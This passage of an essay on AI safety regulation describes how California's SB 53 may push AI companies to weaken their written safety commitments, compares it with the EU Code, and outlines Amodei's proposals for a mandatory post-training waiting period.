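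A law that fines companies for breaking their own safety commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. OpenAI keeps its more ambitious Preparedness Framework separate from the document it wrote for regulators. Anthropic does the same, and its Responsible Scaling Policy states that it handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write such a second, weaker framework, and that the framework contained nothing binding on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei also defended this as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz wondered whether fear of violating SB 53 was also why Anthropic now calls its roadmap items "goals" rather than "commitments". The fine is small for a company that, by Calvin's count, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, but a public finding that it broke its own safety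 rules could harm it more.

Regulators can weaken this incentive by setting the minimum content of safety policies themselves, as the EU Code does in part. The AI Office can object that a risk tier isn't measurable, whereas California mainly holds a company to whatever it chose to write. The public can't easily judge how well the European approach works, because companies may publish only a summary of what they submit.

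Amodei now wants the law to do some of what Anthropic's policy no longer does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, since a rule that binds every company removes the fear of falling behind. According to a Russian news report, РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), one of his proposals is a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. Such a rule would avoid the zone of ambiguity, because the wait would begin without anyone first having to decide whether the model was dangerous. Legislators would still have to define when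 training ends, which is not obvious for models that companies keep improving after release.
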